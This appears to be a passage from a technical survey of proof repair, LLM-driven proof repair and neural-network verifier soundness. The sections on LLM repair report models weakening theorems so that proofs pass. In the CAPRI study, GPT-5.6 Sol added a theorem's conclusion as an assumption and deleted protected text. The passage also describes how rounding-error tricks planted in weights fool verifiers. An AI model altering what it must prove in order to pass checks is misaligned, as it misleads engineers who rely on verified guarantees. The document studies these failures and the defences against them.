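An engineer notices that the conclusion could be stronger and changes it to n ≤ p. Any proof that used the theorem to get n ≤ p + 1 now fails. The engineer gives PUMPKIN PATCH the old and new proofs of the theorem, and the tool takes these steps:

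1. It compares the two statements and infers that the patch must turn n ≤ p into n ≤ p + 1.
2. It compares the two proof terms. Both use induction, starting from the case where p equals m. There, the old term contains an extra step from n ≤ m to n ≤ m + 1, which becomes the candidate patch.
3. It generalises the candidate by replacing m with an arbitrary number, and then applies the result to p.
4. Rocq checks that the finished patch proves what step 1 requires.

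The engineer can then repair each broken proof by applying the patch before the new theorem. Sometimes the engineer can avoid even this edit by adding the patch to a list of hints that Rocq tries automatically.

Whether such a patch is possible depends on the direction of the change. If the engineer had weakened the theorem from n ≤ p to n ≤ p + 1, the patch would have to derive n ≤ p from n ≤ p + 1, which is impossible when n is p + 1. The engineer would have to establish n ≤ p another way wherever a proof relied on it.

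Ringer tested PUMPKIN PATCH on past changes to real projects. One was a new definition of divisibility in Coq's standard library, which had broken 46 proofs. The definition changed from p·r = q for some r to q = r·p. These mean the same thing, but scripts written for one failed on the other. After Ringer repaired one proof as an example, the tool extracted patches in both directions, and these fixed another broken proof. On 50 pairs of small proofs, most designed to strain the tool, it found patches for 33, taking at most 48 milliseconds each.

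These results show that one repair can contain enough information to make others, but they cover only a narrow range of changes. The tool does not support changes that add a hypothesis to a theorem, a constructor to a type or a case to a recursive function, according to the project's documentation, *PUMPKIN PATCH*. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the tool's support for applying patches automatically as preliminary.

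### Carrying proofs from an old type to a new one

*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) presents a later tool, PUMPKIN Pi, which starts from a change to a data type and needs no repaired example. It is designed for changes where the old and new types are equivalent, meaning that there is a function from each type to the other and each function undoes the other. Swapping the constructors of a list type is a simple case, since one can turn every old list into a new one and back without losing information.

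An engineer could reuse the old lemmas by converting each new list into an old one, applying the lemma and converting the result back. But then the old type would have to stay in the code indefinitely. PUMPKIN Pi rewrites the proof so that the old type disappears:

1. It works out which constructors correspond and proves that the two conversions undo each other.
2. It gives both types a common interface, with nil first and cons second. For the new type, this interface puts the swapped constructors back in their old order.
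3. It expresses the old proof term through the interface, substitutes the new type for the old one, and simplifies. The two arguments to the induction principle come out in the new order.
4. It translates the finished term back into tactics, so that the engineer has a readable script to maintain.

For the lemma above, the repaired script would look like this:

```
induction x as [a l IH |].
- simpl. rewrite IH. auto.
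- auto.
```

This is hard to do in a text editor because a tactic has no fixed meaning apart from the search it performs, so it is hard to tell which lines belong to which case. In an example from Ringer and colleagues, six groups of tactics can be ordered in 720 ways, and reordering them would still leave the names in the wrong places. A proof term, by contrast, has a definite structure that PUMPKIN Pi can follow. With one command, the tool repaired the whole list module of Coq's standard library.

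### From unary to binary numbers

Rocq's basic natural numbers are unary. Each one is either 0 or the successor of another number, so 5 is built by applying successor to 0 five times. This suits induction but makes arithmetic slow. Binary numbers allow much faster addition, but they have different constructors. In binary, 5 is built by starting with 1 and appending the digits 0 and 1, which gives 101.

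The two types are equivalent, but their constructors do not match. Ringer and colleagues therefore gave binary numbers a unary interface, consisting of zero, a successor function and an induction principle that goes from n to n + 1. Coq's standard library already had all three.

The old proofs still need some manual work. For unary numbers, Rocq can confirm by computation that (n + 1) + m equals (n + m) + 1, so a proof can use this fact without mentioning it. For binary numbers, the same step needs a lemma. The engineer has to tell PUMPKIN Pi which lemma to use and mark where the old proof uses the step implicitly.

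The resulting theorems are about a slow form of binary addition that imitates unary addition. To get theorems about fast binary addition, Ringer and colleagues still had to prove that the slow and fast versions agree. The whole process took about as long as earlier repairs by hand.

### Where the tool saves time

Other case studies in the paper had mixed results:

| Change | What the engineer supplied | Time compared with repair by hand |
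|---|---|---|
| Lists to vectors of a given length | Proofs about lengths, and edits to the suggested scripts | Hours instead of days |
| Unnamed tuples to named records | Time to learn the tool | Saved time later |
| Swapping two constructors of a small language | A choice among suggested orders | No difference |
| Adding a constructor to that language | Part of the interface, and proofs for the new case | No saving |
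| Swapping two hypotheses | The interface, and notes in the proof | No saving |

The records come from work at Galois, the company behind the s2n proofs, where an engineer used PUMPKIN Pi while verifying TLS handshake code. The engineer was rarely willing to wait more than ten seconds for a result, so Ringer and colleagues made the tool store intermediate results. In the constructor-swapping case, the original tactics were flexible enough to work without repair.

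PUMPKIN Pi saves the most time when it can infer the interface automatically and the proofs are hard to redo. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends the method to types in which different values count as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do among fractions. This covers more changes of representation, but the engineer still needs an equivalence between the old and new types.

### When the old theorem is no longer true

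If PUMPKIN Pi moves a function to a new type, the function behaves as it did before, apart from the new representation. This suits an engineer who is reorganising code, but not one who wants to change what the function does.

Suppose someone changes ++ so that it removes repeated elements. Then [1, 1] ++ nil gives [1], and the lemma x ++ nil = x is false. The proof fails because the guarantee no longer holds, as when the small network failed verification at *a* = 1.6, and no repair tool can restore it. The engineer has to undo the edit or state a weaker lemma, such as one that covers only lists without repeats. Every proof that used the old lemma must then show that its lists have no repeats. Some of those proofs may also fail, so the repair can spread far from the original edit.

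A proof that still passes can also need attention, because the kernel does not check whether a theorem says what people want. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool for Lean that keeps track of which theorem statements a person has reviewed. Its example is a function that moves a number x into the range from lo to hi. An engineer rewrites

max(lo, min(hi, x)) as min(hi, max(lo, x))

The two versions agree whenever lo ≤ hi. If someone passes the limits in the wrong order, the first returns lo and the second returns hi. Theorems that assume lo ≤ hi hold for both versions, so their proofs cannot reveal the difference. ProofPatch sends the affected statements back for human review. This is safer than relying on the kernel alone, but some re-certification work then grows with the number of edits, even if repairing the proofs takes no effort.

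### What proof engineers do after a change

To find out how people handle broken proofs, Ringer and colleagues used a plugin called REPLICA to record everything that eight intermediate and expert users sent to Coq over a month. About 75% of the time, the users fixed a broken proof by changing something earlier, such as a specification. *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts using the verification languages F* and Verus, reports similar findings.

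Repair tools take the new specification as given, so they are most useful once the engineer has settled on it. The REPLICA figure suggests that much of the work comes earlier, while people are still deciding what theorem to prove. But REPLICA's eight users are too few for a reliable percentage, and they were developing new proofs as well as maintaining old ones.

Some of the edits were repetitive enough to automate. In one case, an expert wrapped two arguments of a lemma in a new constructor and made similar edits to ten other definitions and lemmas. The expert then gave up on four of the five lemmas whose proofs had broken. Rocq lets users leave a lemma unproved and continue as if it were true. This is convenient during development, but a release that depends on such a lemma has lost part of its guarantee.

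The problem grows with the size of the proof. CompCert, a verified C compiler, originally had about 35,000 lines, of which 87% were specifications and proofs. The first correctness proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, came to 480,000 lines including specifications. Ringer puts the seL4 project at more than a million lines of proof and over 20 person-years.

Those figures measure the effort of building the proofs, but the effort a later change requires depends on how many of them it affects. If an edit to seL4 affected 1% of a million lines, engineers would have 10,000 lines to re-examine. Ringer notes that people who maintain CompCert and seL4 also report difficulty keeping proofs up to date. Hiding a function's details behind a lemma can reduce the number of proofs a change affects, much as contracts do, but only if engineers correctly guess which details will change.

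### Automatic proofs that fail after harmless edits

Engineers can avoid most handwritten proof scripts by using a language such as Dafny, Verus or F*. They write contracts and a few hints, and the tool turns these into formulas for an SMT solver, the kind of constraint-solving program described earlier. After an edit, the solver searches for a proof again, so there is often no script to repair.

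However, the solver's search relies on heuristics that are sensitive to irrelevant details. Renaming a variable or adding an unrelated fact can change how the solver searches, and a proof that took a second may then time out. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) cites reports of this problem from large projects at Microsoft and Amazon. *Sundance* (2026) cites a 2021 change to the Dafny language meant to stop unrelated edits from affecting a proof.

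In *Incremental Proof Development in Dafny with Module-Based Induction*, Ho and Pit-Claudel (2024) compare how proofs fail in Dafny and Coq. A broken Coq proof usually stops early and displays the goal that remains. Dafny proofs tend to become unstable gradually, until the time they take rises sharply and the engineer has little to investigate. Ho and Pit-Claudel use Dafny's modules to imitate Coq's induction principles, which divides a proof into separate cases and makes it more stable.

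A tool called Mariposa identifies unstable proofs by making irrelevant changes to a solver's input and checking whether the proof still succeeds, but it doesn't measure how unstable they are. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability* proposes a score based on running time and measures its median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the middle value. Suppose five harmless variants of a proof take 2, 10, 20, 35 and 50 seconds. The middle value is 20, and the distances from it are 18, 10, 0, 15 and 30, so the median absolute deviation is 15 seconds. All five variants succeed within a one-minute limit, so a simple success rate wouldn't show this instability.

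Engineers can reduce instability by giving the solver less to search through. Shake, a method from the same line of research as Mariposa, removes facts that are unlikely to matter to a proof. A related tool, Cazamariposas, looks for general rules that cause the instability and suggests repairs.

Tools can realistically standardise names and the order of facts, which would protect proofs from the most trivial edits. Converting all logically equivalent inputs to one standard form would stop any irrelevant edit from having an effect. But recognising every equivalent input is at least as hard as proving theorems, because a formula is always true exactly when it is equivalent to "true".

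## Repairing machine-checked proofs with language models

PUMPKIN Pi can repair a proof only when the old and new types are equivalent, but a language model can attempt a repair even when they are not. The model reads the broken proof and the checker's error message, then writes a new proof. If the checker rejects it, the model tries again with the new message, until a proof passes or the attempts run out. The approach goes back to Baldur (2023), a system by First, Rabe, Ringer and Brun in which a model writes whole Isabelle proofs and revises them using the prover's messages.

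As with other repair tools, a wrong proof costs only time, because the kernel rejects it. But the kernel checks the proof against whatever theorem is in the file. In the previous section, the lemma x ++ nil = x became false when ++ started removing repeated elements. A model that can edit the whole file could change the lemma to

if x ++ nil = x, then x ++ nil = x

This is true however ++ behaves, so Rocq would accept it. The build would pass again, but the guarantee would be gone.

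When the theorem stays fixed, error messages do help. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) compared a search that only drew new proof steps with one that also tried to repair failed steps, using a set of mathematical exercises from *Lean Workbook*. Repair raised the number of theorems proved from 21 to 39, including all 21 that were proved without it.

### Showing the model a counterexample

An error message often identifies the condition that failed but not the reason. For example, suppose a Verus program adds up the numbers from 1 to n. Each pass through its loop raises i by 1 and then adds i to sum, and the loop stops when i is no longer below n. Verus cannot check a loop of unknown length pass by pass, so the engineer supplies loop invariants, which are facts that hold at the start of every pass. Here the invariants are sum = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n.

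If the second invariant is missing, Verus reports only that it cannot prove the final result. A counterexample such as n = 3, i = 5, sum = 15 is more useful. This state satisfies the remaining invariant and ends the loop, but the sum should be 6. The program never reaches i = 5 when n = 3, so the proof needs another invariant to exclude that state.

Verus's own solver rarely provides anything this readable. For a function that finds the largest element of an array, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, found that Verus produced a 7,083-line query, to which the solver answered "unknown" with a 3,130-line log. Their tool, ExVerus, gets counterexamples another way:

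1. A language model writes a small solver query about the failed condition, using the program's own variable names. It may simplify the problem, for example by assuming that the array has two elements.
2. The solver returns several concrete states. If an invariant failed, ExVerus puts each state into a copy of the loop and runs Verus to confirm the failure.
3. The model judges whether the real program could reach these states. If it could, the invariant is wrong and needs replacing. If not, the invariants are too weak.
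4. The model writes several new versions of the proof. For invariant errors, ExVerus keeps the one that rules out the most confirmed counterexamples.

The model's query and its judgement can both be wrong without endangering the result, because Verus still has to accept the final proof.

The table shows the share of tasks solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model. AutoVerus is an earlier tool that relies on handwritten repair advice for each type of error.

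| Collection | Tasks | Error messages only | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 146 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| DafnyBench | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| LeetCode | 28 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| HumanEval | 68 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 41.2% |

The plain error-message loop is a fairer baseline than AutoVerus, which ran on a newer version of Verus than the one it was built for. ExVerus beat the loop by 12 points on HumanEval but by only one task on LeetCode.

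These tests begin with a program that has no proof, so the tool mostly repairs the model's own mistakes. In a smaller experiment that is closer to maintenance, Yang and colleagues collected 187 nearly correct proofs that each needed a change to one invariant, and allowed one attempt to repair each. ExVerus fixed 106 with ten counterexamples and 100 with one, so the first counterexample probably provides most of the benefit.

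### Training a model to write the counterexamples

ExVerus needs several model calls and solver queries for each repair. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) describes TopoVerus, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write a counterexample, an explanation and a repaired proof in one response. Nothing checks the counterexample itself, but training rewards the model when Verus accepts the repair, so the model learns to write counterexamples that lead to working proofs.

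When several invariants are missing, their order matters because some depend on others. In a binary search, one invariant might state that every element left of position `low` is smaller than the target. Verus can use it only after the proof establishes that `low` is a valid position in the array. TopoVerus therefore gets an extra reward for writing invariants in an order that respects such dependencies. It gets no reward if it changes the program or its specification.

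On 471 problems, TopoVerus solved 61.6% in one run of up to ten repair steps, compared with 55.9% for Sonnet 4.5, the strongest baseline. However, 266 of those problems are obfuscated variants, with changes such as renamed variables. On the other 205, TopoVerus solved about 51% and Sonnet about 48%. The training clearly improved a small model, but the larger, general-purpose Sonnet did much better on 53 tasks taken from real systems software, the kind of code that teams maintain. Sonnet solved 75.5% of them and TopoVerus 30.2%.

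The counterexamples also helped other models. Sun and colleagues gave Sonnet 118 difficult failed proofs, each with a written diagnosis. Sonnet repaired 31.4% of the proofs when the diagnosis was ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 39.0% when it was a counterexample from TopoVerus.

### Whether generated proofs survive refactoring

Proofs written by three specialised proving models needed repair less often than handwritten ones in the Lean stress test described in the previous section. Mandiga and Li compared them on the 21 to 25 tasks for which both existed. The models' proofs survived 59% to 63% of the edits, and the handwritten ones about 43%.

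This comparison covers only short programs without recursion, and the handwritten proofs were written to show that the tasks were solvable, not to survive edits. The models also failed to prove most of the original programs, finding valid proofs for only 14% to 16% of 189 tasks in five attempts each. The chance that a task had a proof and that the proof survived a random edit was 9% to 10% for the models and 12% for the handwritten set, which covered 46 tasks.

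Whether a proof survives an edit to the code depends heavily on which proof the model writes. Among tasks for which one model wrote several valid proofs, 54% to 71% had at least one edit that broke some of the proofs but not others. Some proofs began by stating that the function equals its original body, which Lean can confirm by computation. In a direct comparison on the same edits, these proofs survived all nine cases in which code moved into a helper function, while other proofs survived two. But the proofs that began this way failed all four cases in which the edit rewrote the body. A team could generate several proofs and keep the one that survives the most trial edits, although Mandiga and Li did not test this.

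### Proving theorems from seL4 again

If a lemma is still true after an edit, an engineer can discard the broken proof and ask a model for a new one. How well this might work in a large project depends on how many of the project's theorems a model can prove from scratch. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on about 2,800 theorems from seL4, whose proofs are in Isabelle.

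The system searches one proof step at a time. A small model, trained on other seL4 proofs, suggests up to 128 next steps. If Isabelle rejects a step because it names a lemma that does not exist, a simple program substitutes the most similar real name. Other tools look for counterexamples to the remaining goals and drop any that are false. If the search fails, the system passes its most promising unfinished proofs to Sledgehammer, which sends Isabelle goals to outside solvers.

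The system proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It proved 69.8% of the theorems from three parts of seL4 that were absent from the training data. But most of the theorems it proved had short human proofs. It proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines, and the proofs it could replace make up only 36.2% of the lines of proof in the test. It found 58% of its proofs within ten minutes, though a few took so long that the average was over two hours.

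This experiment tests proof generation on theorems that people had already proved, so the statements were known to be true and the library contained the lemmas needed to prove them. After an edit, an engineer may not know whether a statement is true, and the library may lack the necessary lemmas.

### When the old invariant becomes false

CertiGC is a garbage collector, a program that finds and frees memory no longer in use. It is written in C and verified in Rocq. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, Wang (2026) describes how a new feature broke the collector's proof and how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped repair it.

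The collector divides objects into generations by age. Most objects fall out of use soon after they are created, so it usually saves time by examining only a young generation and copying whatever is still in use to an older one. In the original version, programs could not change an object after creating it, so an old object could never point to a younger one. The proof relied on this invariant.

The new version allows programs to change existing objects. Suppose a program updates an object x in generation 2 to point to an object y in generation 0. When the collector next examines generation 0, it does not scan x, so it could miss y and free memory that the program still needs. To prevent this, the new version records the location of every such pointer in a "remembered set" and treats those locations as extra starting points.

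The old invariant was now false, so no repair to the proof scripts could have proved it. Codex proposed a replacement, which states that every pointer from an older object to a younger one is in the remembered set. Wang decided this was the right condition for the new collector. Codex then did most of the long, repetitive work of proving that each step of a collection preserves it.

Wang also limited what Codex could change. Codex could add or alter lemmas freely, but new or changed definitions needed discussion. It could not add assumptions to a C function's specification without evidence that the program needed them. An extra assumption would often have made a proof easier by excluding the difficult cases.

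Rocq accepted the main theorem after eight days. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still assumed the old invariant that no old object points to a younger one. Every proof passed, but this assumption excluded the new feature from the result about the C code. The assumption was left over from the original proof and had not been introduced by Codex. Removing it required changes at several levels of the proof.

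The repair took 12 days, 415 human prompts and about 59 hours of Codex activity, after more than a year of intermittent human groundwork. Without a comparison to a person working alone, it is unclear how much time Codex saved. The case shows that repairing a proof can require a new specification, and that passing the kernel's check did not reveal that the old specification was outdated.

### Repairs that change the theorem

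The CertiGC audit depended on someone thinking to look. For simpler repairs, a program can check whether a model has changed anything it should have left alone. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, built such a check for Isabelle. A developer writes an edit contract, a file that names the theorem and marks the part of the proof that the model may change. A repair counts only if Isabelle accepts the new version and the change also passes three tests:

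- Every byte outside the marked region is the same as before.
- The theorem is still there.
- The file contains no forbidden commands, such as `sorry`, which tells Isabelle to accept a theorem without proof.

The first test rejects any change outside the marked region, even an extra space, because an exact comparison is easier to trust than a judgement about which changes are harmless.

Woodcock and colleagues tried five ways of using GPT-5.6 Sol to repair 12 broken proofs, with three runs each. Six were real past failures, and the researchers created the other six by deleting working proofs. A run ended as soon as Isabelle accepted a version, even if that version broke the contract.

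| What the model could edit | Attempts | Error shown at the start | Valid repairs | Accepted by Isabelle but outside the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1 | No | 22 of 36 | 0 |
| Whole file | 1 | Yes | 24 of 36 | 0 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | Yes | 31 of 36 | 3 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | No | 32 of 36 | 3 |
| Proof body only | Up to 4 | Yes | 29 of 36 | 0 |

The 180 runs produced 138 valid repairs. Isabelle accepted 144 final versions, but six of those were invalid because the model had altered protected text. In one, it had added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption, as in the list example above. In the other five, it had deleted protected text around the proof.

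All six came from two theorems in one development, so the 4% rate is weak evidence about other projects. However, they occurred only when the model had several attempts at the whole file. Those workflows also produced the most passing builds, so a team choosing by that measure would have picked them.

A model that can return only the proof body cannot make such changes to the theorem. This mode gave 29 valid repairs, against 31 for the matching whole-file workflow. The entire difference came from one theorem, which the whole-file workflow repaired in two of three runs and the proof-body workflow in none. In the proof-body workflow, the model received the proof body and the error instead of the whole file. It might have done better if it could read the whole file but edit only the proof.

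Extra attempts mostly made the model more consistent. It repaired 10 of the 12 proofs at least once with one attempt and no error message, and 11 with up to four attempts. The real past failures were harder to repair than the artificial failures made by deleting proofs. With several attempts, every workflow succeeded in all 18 runs on deleted proofs but in only 11 to 14 of the 18 runs on past failures.

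The sample is small and comes from four developments that the researchers themselves maintain. Nobody has formally verified the contract checker, though it is a much simpler program than a proof assistant.

### Allowing larger repairs

Letting the model edit only proof bodies is a sensible default, but it could not have repaired CertiGC, which needed new lemmas, a new invariant and a new specification. Even a routine repair may need a helper lemma. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes a less restrictive approach for Lean, in which the model may write helper lemmas as well as the proof but cannot change the theorem or definitions. The model can also report exactly what is blocking the proof instead of trying to change what it has to prove.

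Even if a theorem's text is locked, changing the definitions it uses can change its meaning. For example, if someone redefined ++ to return its first list and ignore the second, the lemma x ++ nil = x would look the same but be trivially true. To catch such changes, *ProofPatch* stores a fingerprint of each approved statement together with the definitions it depends on. A developer can also pin a statement, which blocks any edit that changes it. In 344 runs of a language-model agent, no change to a pinned statement got through.

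This protection doesn't have to add much reviewing. In a test on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Lean's mathematics library, the tool sent 118 of 12,898 simulated approvals (about 0.9%) back for review. It would presumably send back many more after an edit to a widely used definition.

Some evaluations now also check that the model has not changed what it was asked to prove. Zhong and Si (2025), in *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*, count a proof as successful only if the verifier accepts it and the code and specification are unchanged. Without this rule, success rates could include proofs of easier theorems.

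### What people still have to do

Language models are making proofs cheaper to write and repair, most clearly when the proofs are short and the theorems are known to be true. ExVerus cost about four cents per task with an inexpensive model. An engineer may soon be able to have a model repair most routine breakage overnight and look only at what it could not fix.

Specifications are harder to delegate to a model than proofs. The proof engineers in the REPLICA study usually fixed a broken proof by changing something earlier, such as a specification. A model restricted to the proof body cannot make those changes, and one with wider permission can make wrong changes that the kernel does not detect. Models can still suggest changes, as Codex did for CertiGC, but only someone who knows what the program is for can judge them.

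That review is smaller than the work it replaces. According to He and colleagues, the simplest abstract specification of seL4 has about 3,000 lines, a small fraction of the length of its proofs. If a model maintains the proofs, people can focus on the specification and the definitions and assumptions it relies on. They have to recheck these whenever an edit changes what the software is supposed to do, and generating proofs faster does not shorten that review.

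## Accepting a new version into a working system

Before deploying new weights that a verifier has reported as "verified", the team needs to know whether the verifier was right and whether the rest of the system is still safe with the new component. In some industries, the team also needs to know whether a regulator has to approve the change.

### When the verifier is wrong

It is easier to check a counterexample than a claim that none exists. Even complete verifiers have bugs and rounding errors that an attacker could exploit, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Some also use a general-purpose optimization solver for the hardest computations. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in such a solver, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity describe in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025).

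A mature verifier is a large library written for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls verifying it directly close to infeasible. It is easier to have the verifier write out its proof and let a much simpler program check it. Engineers then need to trust only the checker, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how this works in Marabou. The proof is a tree of cases, like the ones IVAN reuses. The checker confirms that each intermediate step in the tree follows one of a few permitted rules. At each leaf, it needs evidence that the case contains no counterexample.

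That evidence comes from Farkas' lemma, a result about linear constraints. If a set of constraints has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get something plainly false. On the right half of the small network, with *a* = 1, a counterexample would have to satisfy

x + y = 1.5, x ≤ 1, y ≤ 0

The constraints x + y = 1.5, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0 cannot all hold, because adding the two inequalities gives x + y ≤ 1. Each inequality has a multiplier of 1 in this sum. If *a*, the coefficient of x, rises from 1 to 1.2, the equation becomes 1.2x + y = 1.5. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 1.2 and adding y ≤ 0 then gives 1.2x + y ≤ 1.2, which still contradicts the equation. In a large network, finding the multipliers takes a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

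If a rounding error led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning. Another proof-producing solver can then try to supply a correct proof for that leaf.

The main drawback is the size of the proof. A proof may need a contradiction for every leaf, and the number of leaves can grow exponentially. It may be impossible to keep all such proofs reasonably short, because a way to do so would settle a major open problem by showing that NP = coNP. Reusing an old search could also shorten the proof, because pruning like IVAN's can leave fewer cases, and so fewer contradictions to write down.

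The checker can also have bugs. Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou and written in C++, which left doubts about its floating-point calculations. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the use of Farkas' lemma (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2024). An earlier report on the same project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes a checker that calculates with exact numbers. Exact calculation makes large proofs harder to handle, so the checker has several modes that balance reliability against scale.

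A checker is especially useful to a team that re-certifies often, because it stays the same while the networks and the verifier change. The team can then take more risks with the verifier. If the verifier wrongly kept a learned conflict after fine-tuning, it could skip inputs, but it could not produce a valid proof for the part it skipped. The checker takes the specification as given, so someone still has to make sure nobody has weakened it.

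### Exact numbers and the network that runs

A checker that uses exact arithmetic confirms a theorem about the network as a formula over real numbers. The deployed network usually computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after each operation, so its output can differ slightly from the formula's. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed network computes. They argue that none of the leading verifiers they know of achieves practical soundness.

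Take the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 1 in exact arithmetic. In single precision, a common format with about seven decimal digits, it gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds the sum back to 16,777,216. Subtracting before adding gives 1 again, so the order matters as well as the precision. Hardware that does many additions in parallel may not use the same order every time.

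In the small network these errors are tiny, and the margin of 0.5 absorbs them. But someone who wanted to mislead the verifier could build the sum above, with result g, into the network and subtract 2(1 − g) from the output. A verifier working in double precision, which has about sixteen digits, computes g = 1, so the extra term is zero and the verifier proves y ≥ 0. In single precision g = 0, so every output falls by 2, to between −1.5 and −0.5. The deployed network then violates the specification on every input, although the proof about the exact formula is correct.

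Matching the verifier's precision to the deployed system's is not enough, because the order of operations also affects the result. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic can bound the floating-point result if an order of operations that produces the extreme value is known, but cannot in general do so if the order is unknown or varies. They built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculation and change their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

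Such an attack requires control over the weights and knowledge of where the network will run, so ordinary fine-tuning by a trusted team is unlikely to produce one. The risk is greater when the new version comes from an outside supplier. Rounding can also cause trouble without a planted fault. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes images that use rounding error to violate the verifier's guarantee for robust classifiers of digits and small photographs.

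One remedy is a quantized network that uses whole numbers, since adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as multiples of one small step and allows a firm bound on the rounding error. Researchers are also working on guarantees for floating-point arithmetic, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

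Moving a network to a new processor can void a guarantee about its computed outputs, even if its weights are unchanged. The new certificate should therefore name the hardware, software and number format as well as the weights.

### Contracts between the network and the system

A correct proof about the network's outputs does not establish how the vehicle or device around it will behave. Engineers can connect the two with assume-guarantee contracts. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, define these as assumptions about a component's inputs together with guarantees about its outputs. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares them to datasheets. A circuit designer relies on a chip's datasheet and does not need to know the transistor layout.

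Suppose the small network helps one vehicle follow another. Once a second it receives the gap between them, scaled so that x = −1 means 10 meters and x = 1 means 30 meters. Its output y is how many meters per second slower than the vehicle ahead the follower should drive, so a negative y closes the gap. When the gap is above 30 meters, ordinary code takes over and closes it by at most 1 meter per second. For simplicity, assume that the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the follower responds perfectly.

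The network's contract is

assume −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, guarantee y ≥ 0

The engineers want to prove that the gap never drops below 10 meters. It starts at 10 meters or more. If it is between 10 and 30 meters, the contract ensures that it does not shrink over the next second. If it is above 30 meters, it can fall no lower than 29 meters in that second. Either way, the gap is still at least 10 meters a second later, and repeating the argument for each second covers the whole journey.

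Neither *a* nor *b* appears in this argument. If fine-tuning raises *a* to 1.2, the engineers have to prove the contract again for the new network, but they can keep the argument about the vehicle unchanged. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. The engineers first prove that a control loop is safe for any controller that obeys a certain condition. They then use a verifier to check whether the network ever breaks that condition in a state the loop can safely be in. If the verifier is sound and finds no such case, the safety proof applies to the loop with that network. An unsound verifier could miss a violation and leave the system unsafe.

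The engineers can also accept a network with a stronger contract than the old one. A version that guarantees y ≥ 0.2, or that meets the old guarantee over a wider range of inputs, can replace the old version wherever it was used.

Suppose *a* rises to 1.6. At a gap of 30 meters the output is −0.1, and the contract fails for gaps above about 29.4 meters. The vehicle is not in danger, because it closes in only when it is far away, and then very slowly. But the old system proof relied on a guarantee that is now false. The engineers could write a new contract that requires y ≥ 0 for gaps up to 29 meters and y ≥ −0.1 between 29 and 30. The network meets this contract, and the argument about the gap needs only a small change. In a real vehicle, they would also have to check every other component that relied on the old guarantee.

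A contract also covers situations that tests on recorded data can miss. A controller's outputs affect its later inputs, so a new version will bring the vehicle into different situations from the old one. Recordings made with the old version may contain few of these, but the contract covers every gap from 10 to 30 meters.

Good contracts are hard to find, and *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) names this as the main challenge. Finding one is manageable for a controller that receives a distance. For a network that processes camera images, the natural guarantee would be that it reports every pedestrian, but a pedestrian is hard to define mathematically.

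### When the inputs move

The contract guarantees nothing if its assumption is false. Suppose another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 4 meters, so x = −1.6. The original network, with *a* = *b* = 1, outputs −0.1, and the vehicle creeps towards the car in front. The network is unchanged and its proof is still correct, but the proof covers only gaps from 10 to 30 meters.

If the engineers expect such inputs, they must extend the assumption and prove the guarantee over the wider range. The quick tests for larger input ranges may help, but here the guarantee is false at 4 meters, so they must either retrain the network or stop the code from using it below 10 meters. The next section covers another approach, monitoring the assumptions while the system runs, which Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) present in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*.

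An update to one component can also shift the inputs of another. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk. The second uses that score to advise on anesthesia, and the third uses it to set the sensitivity of alarms after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its system on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the second and third systems may now receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them, so the alarms could become less reliable even though the alarm system hasn't changed.

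A contract on the range of scores would catch only some of these cases, because a score of 0.7 can come to represent a different level of risk and still be within the permitted range. The contract would also have to state what level of risk a score represents, and engineers would probably have to check that with patient data.

### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that retrained its network every month could spend much of its time on these applications.

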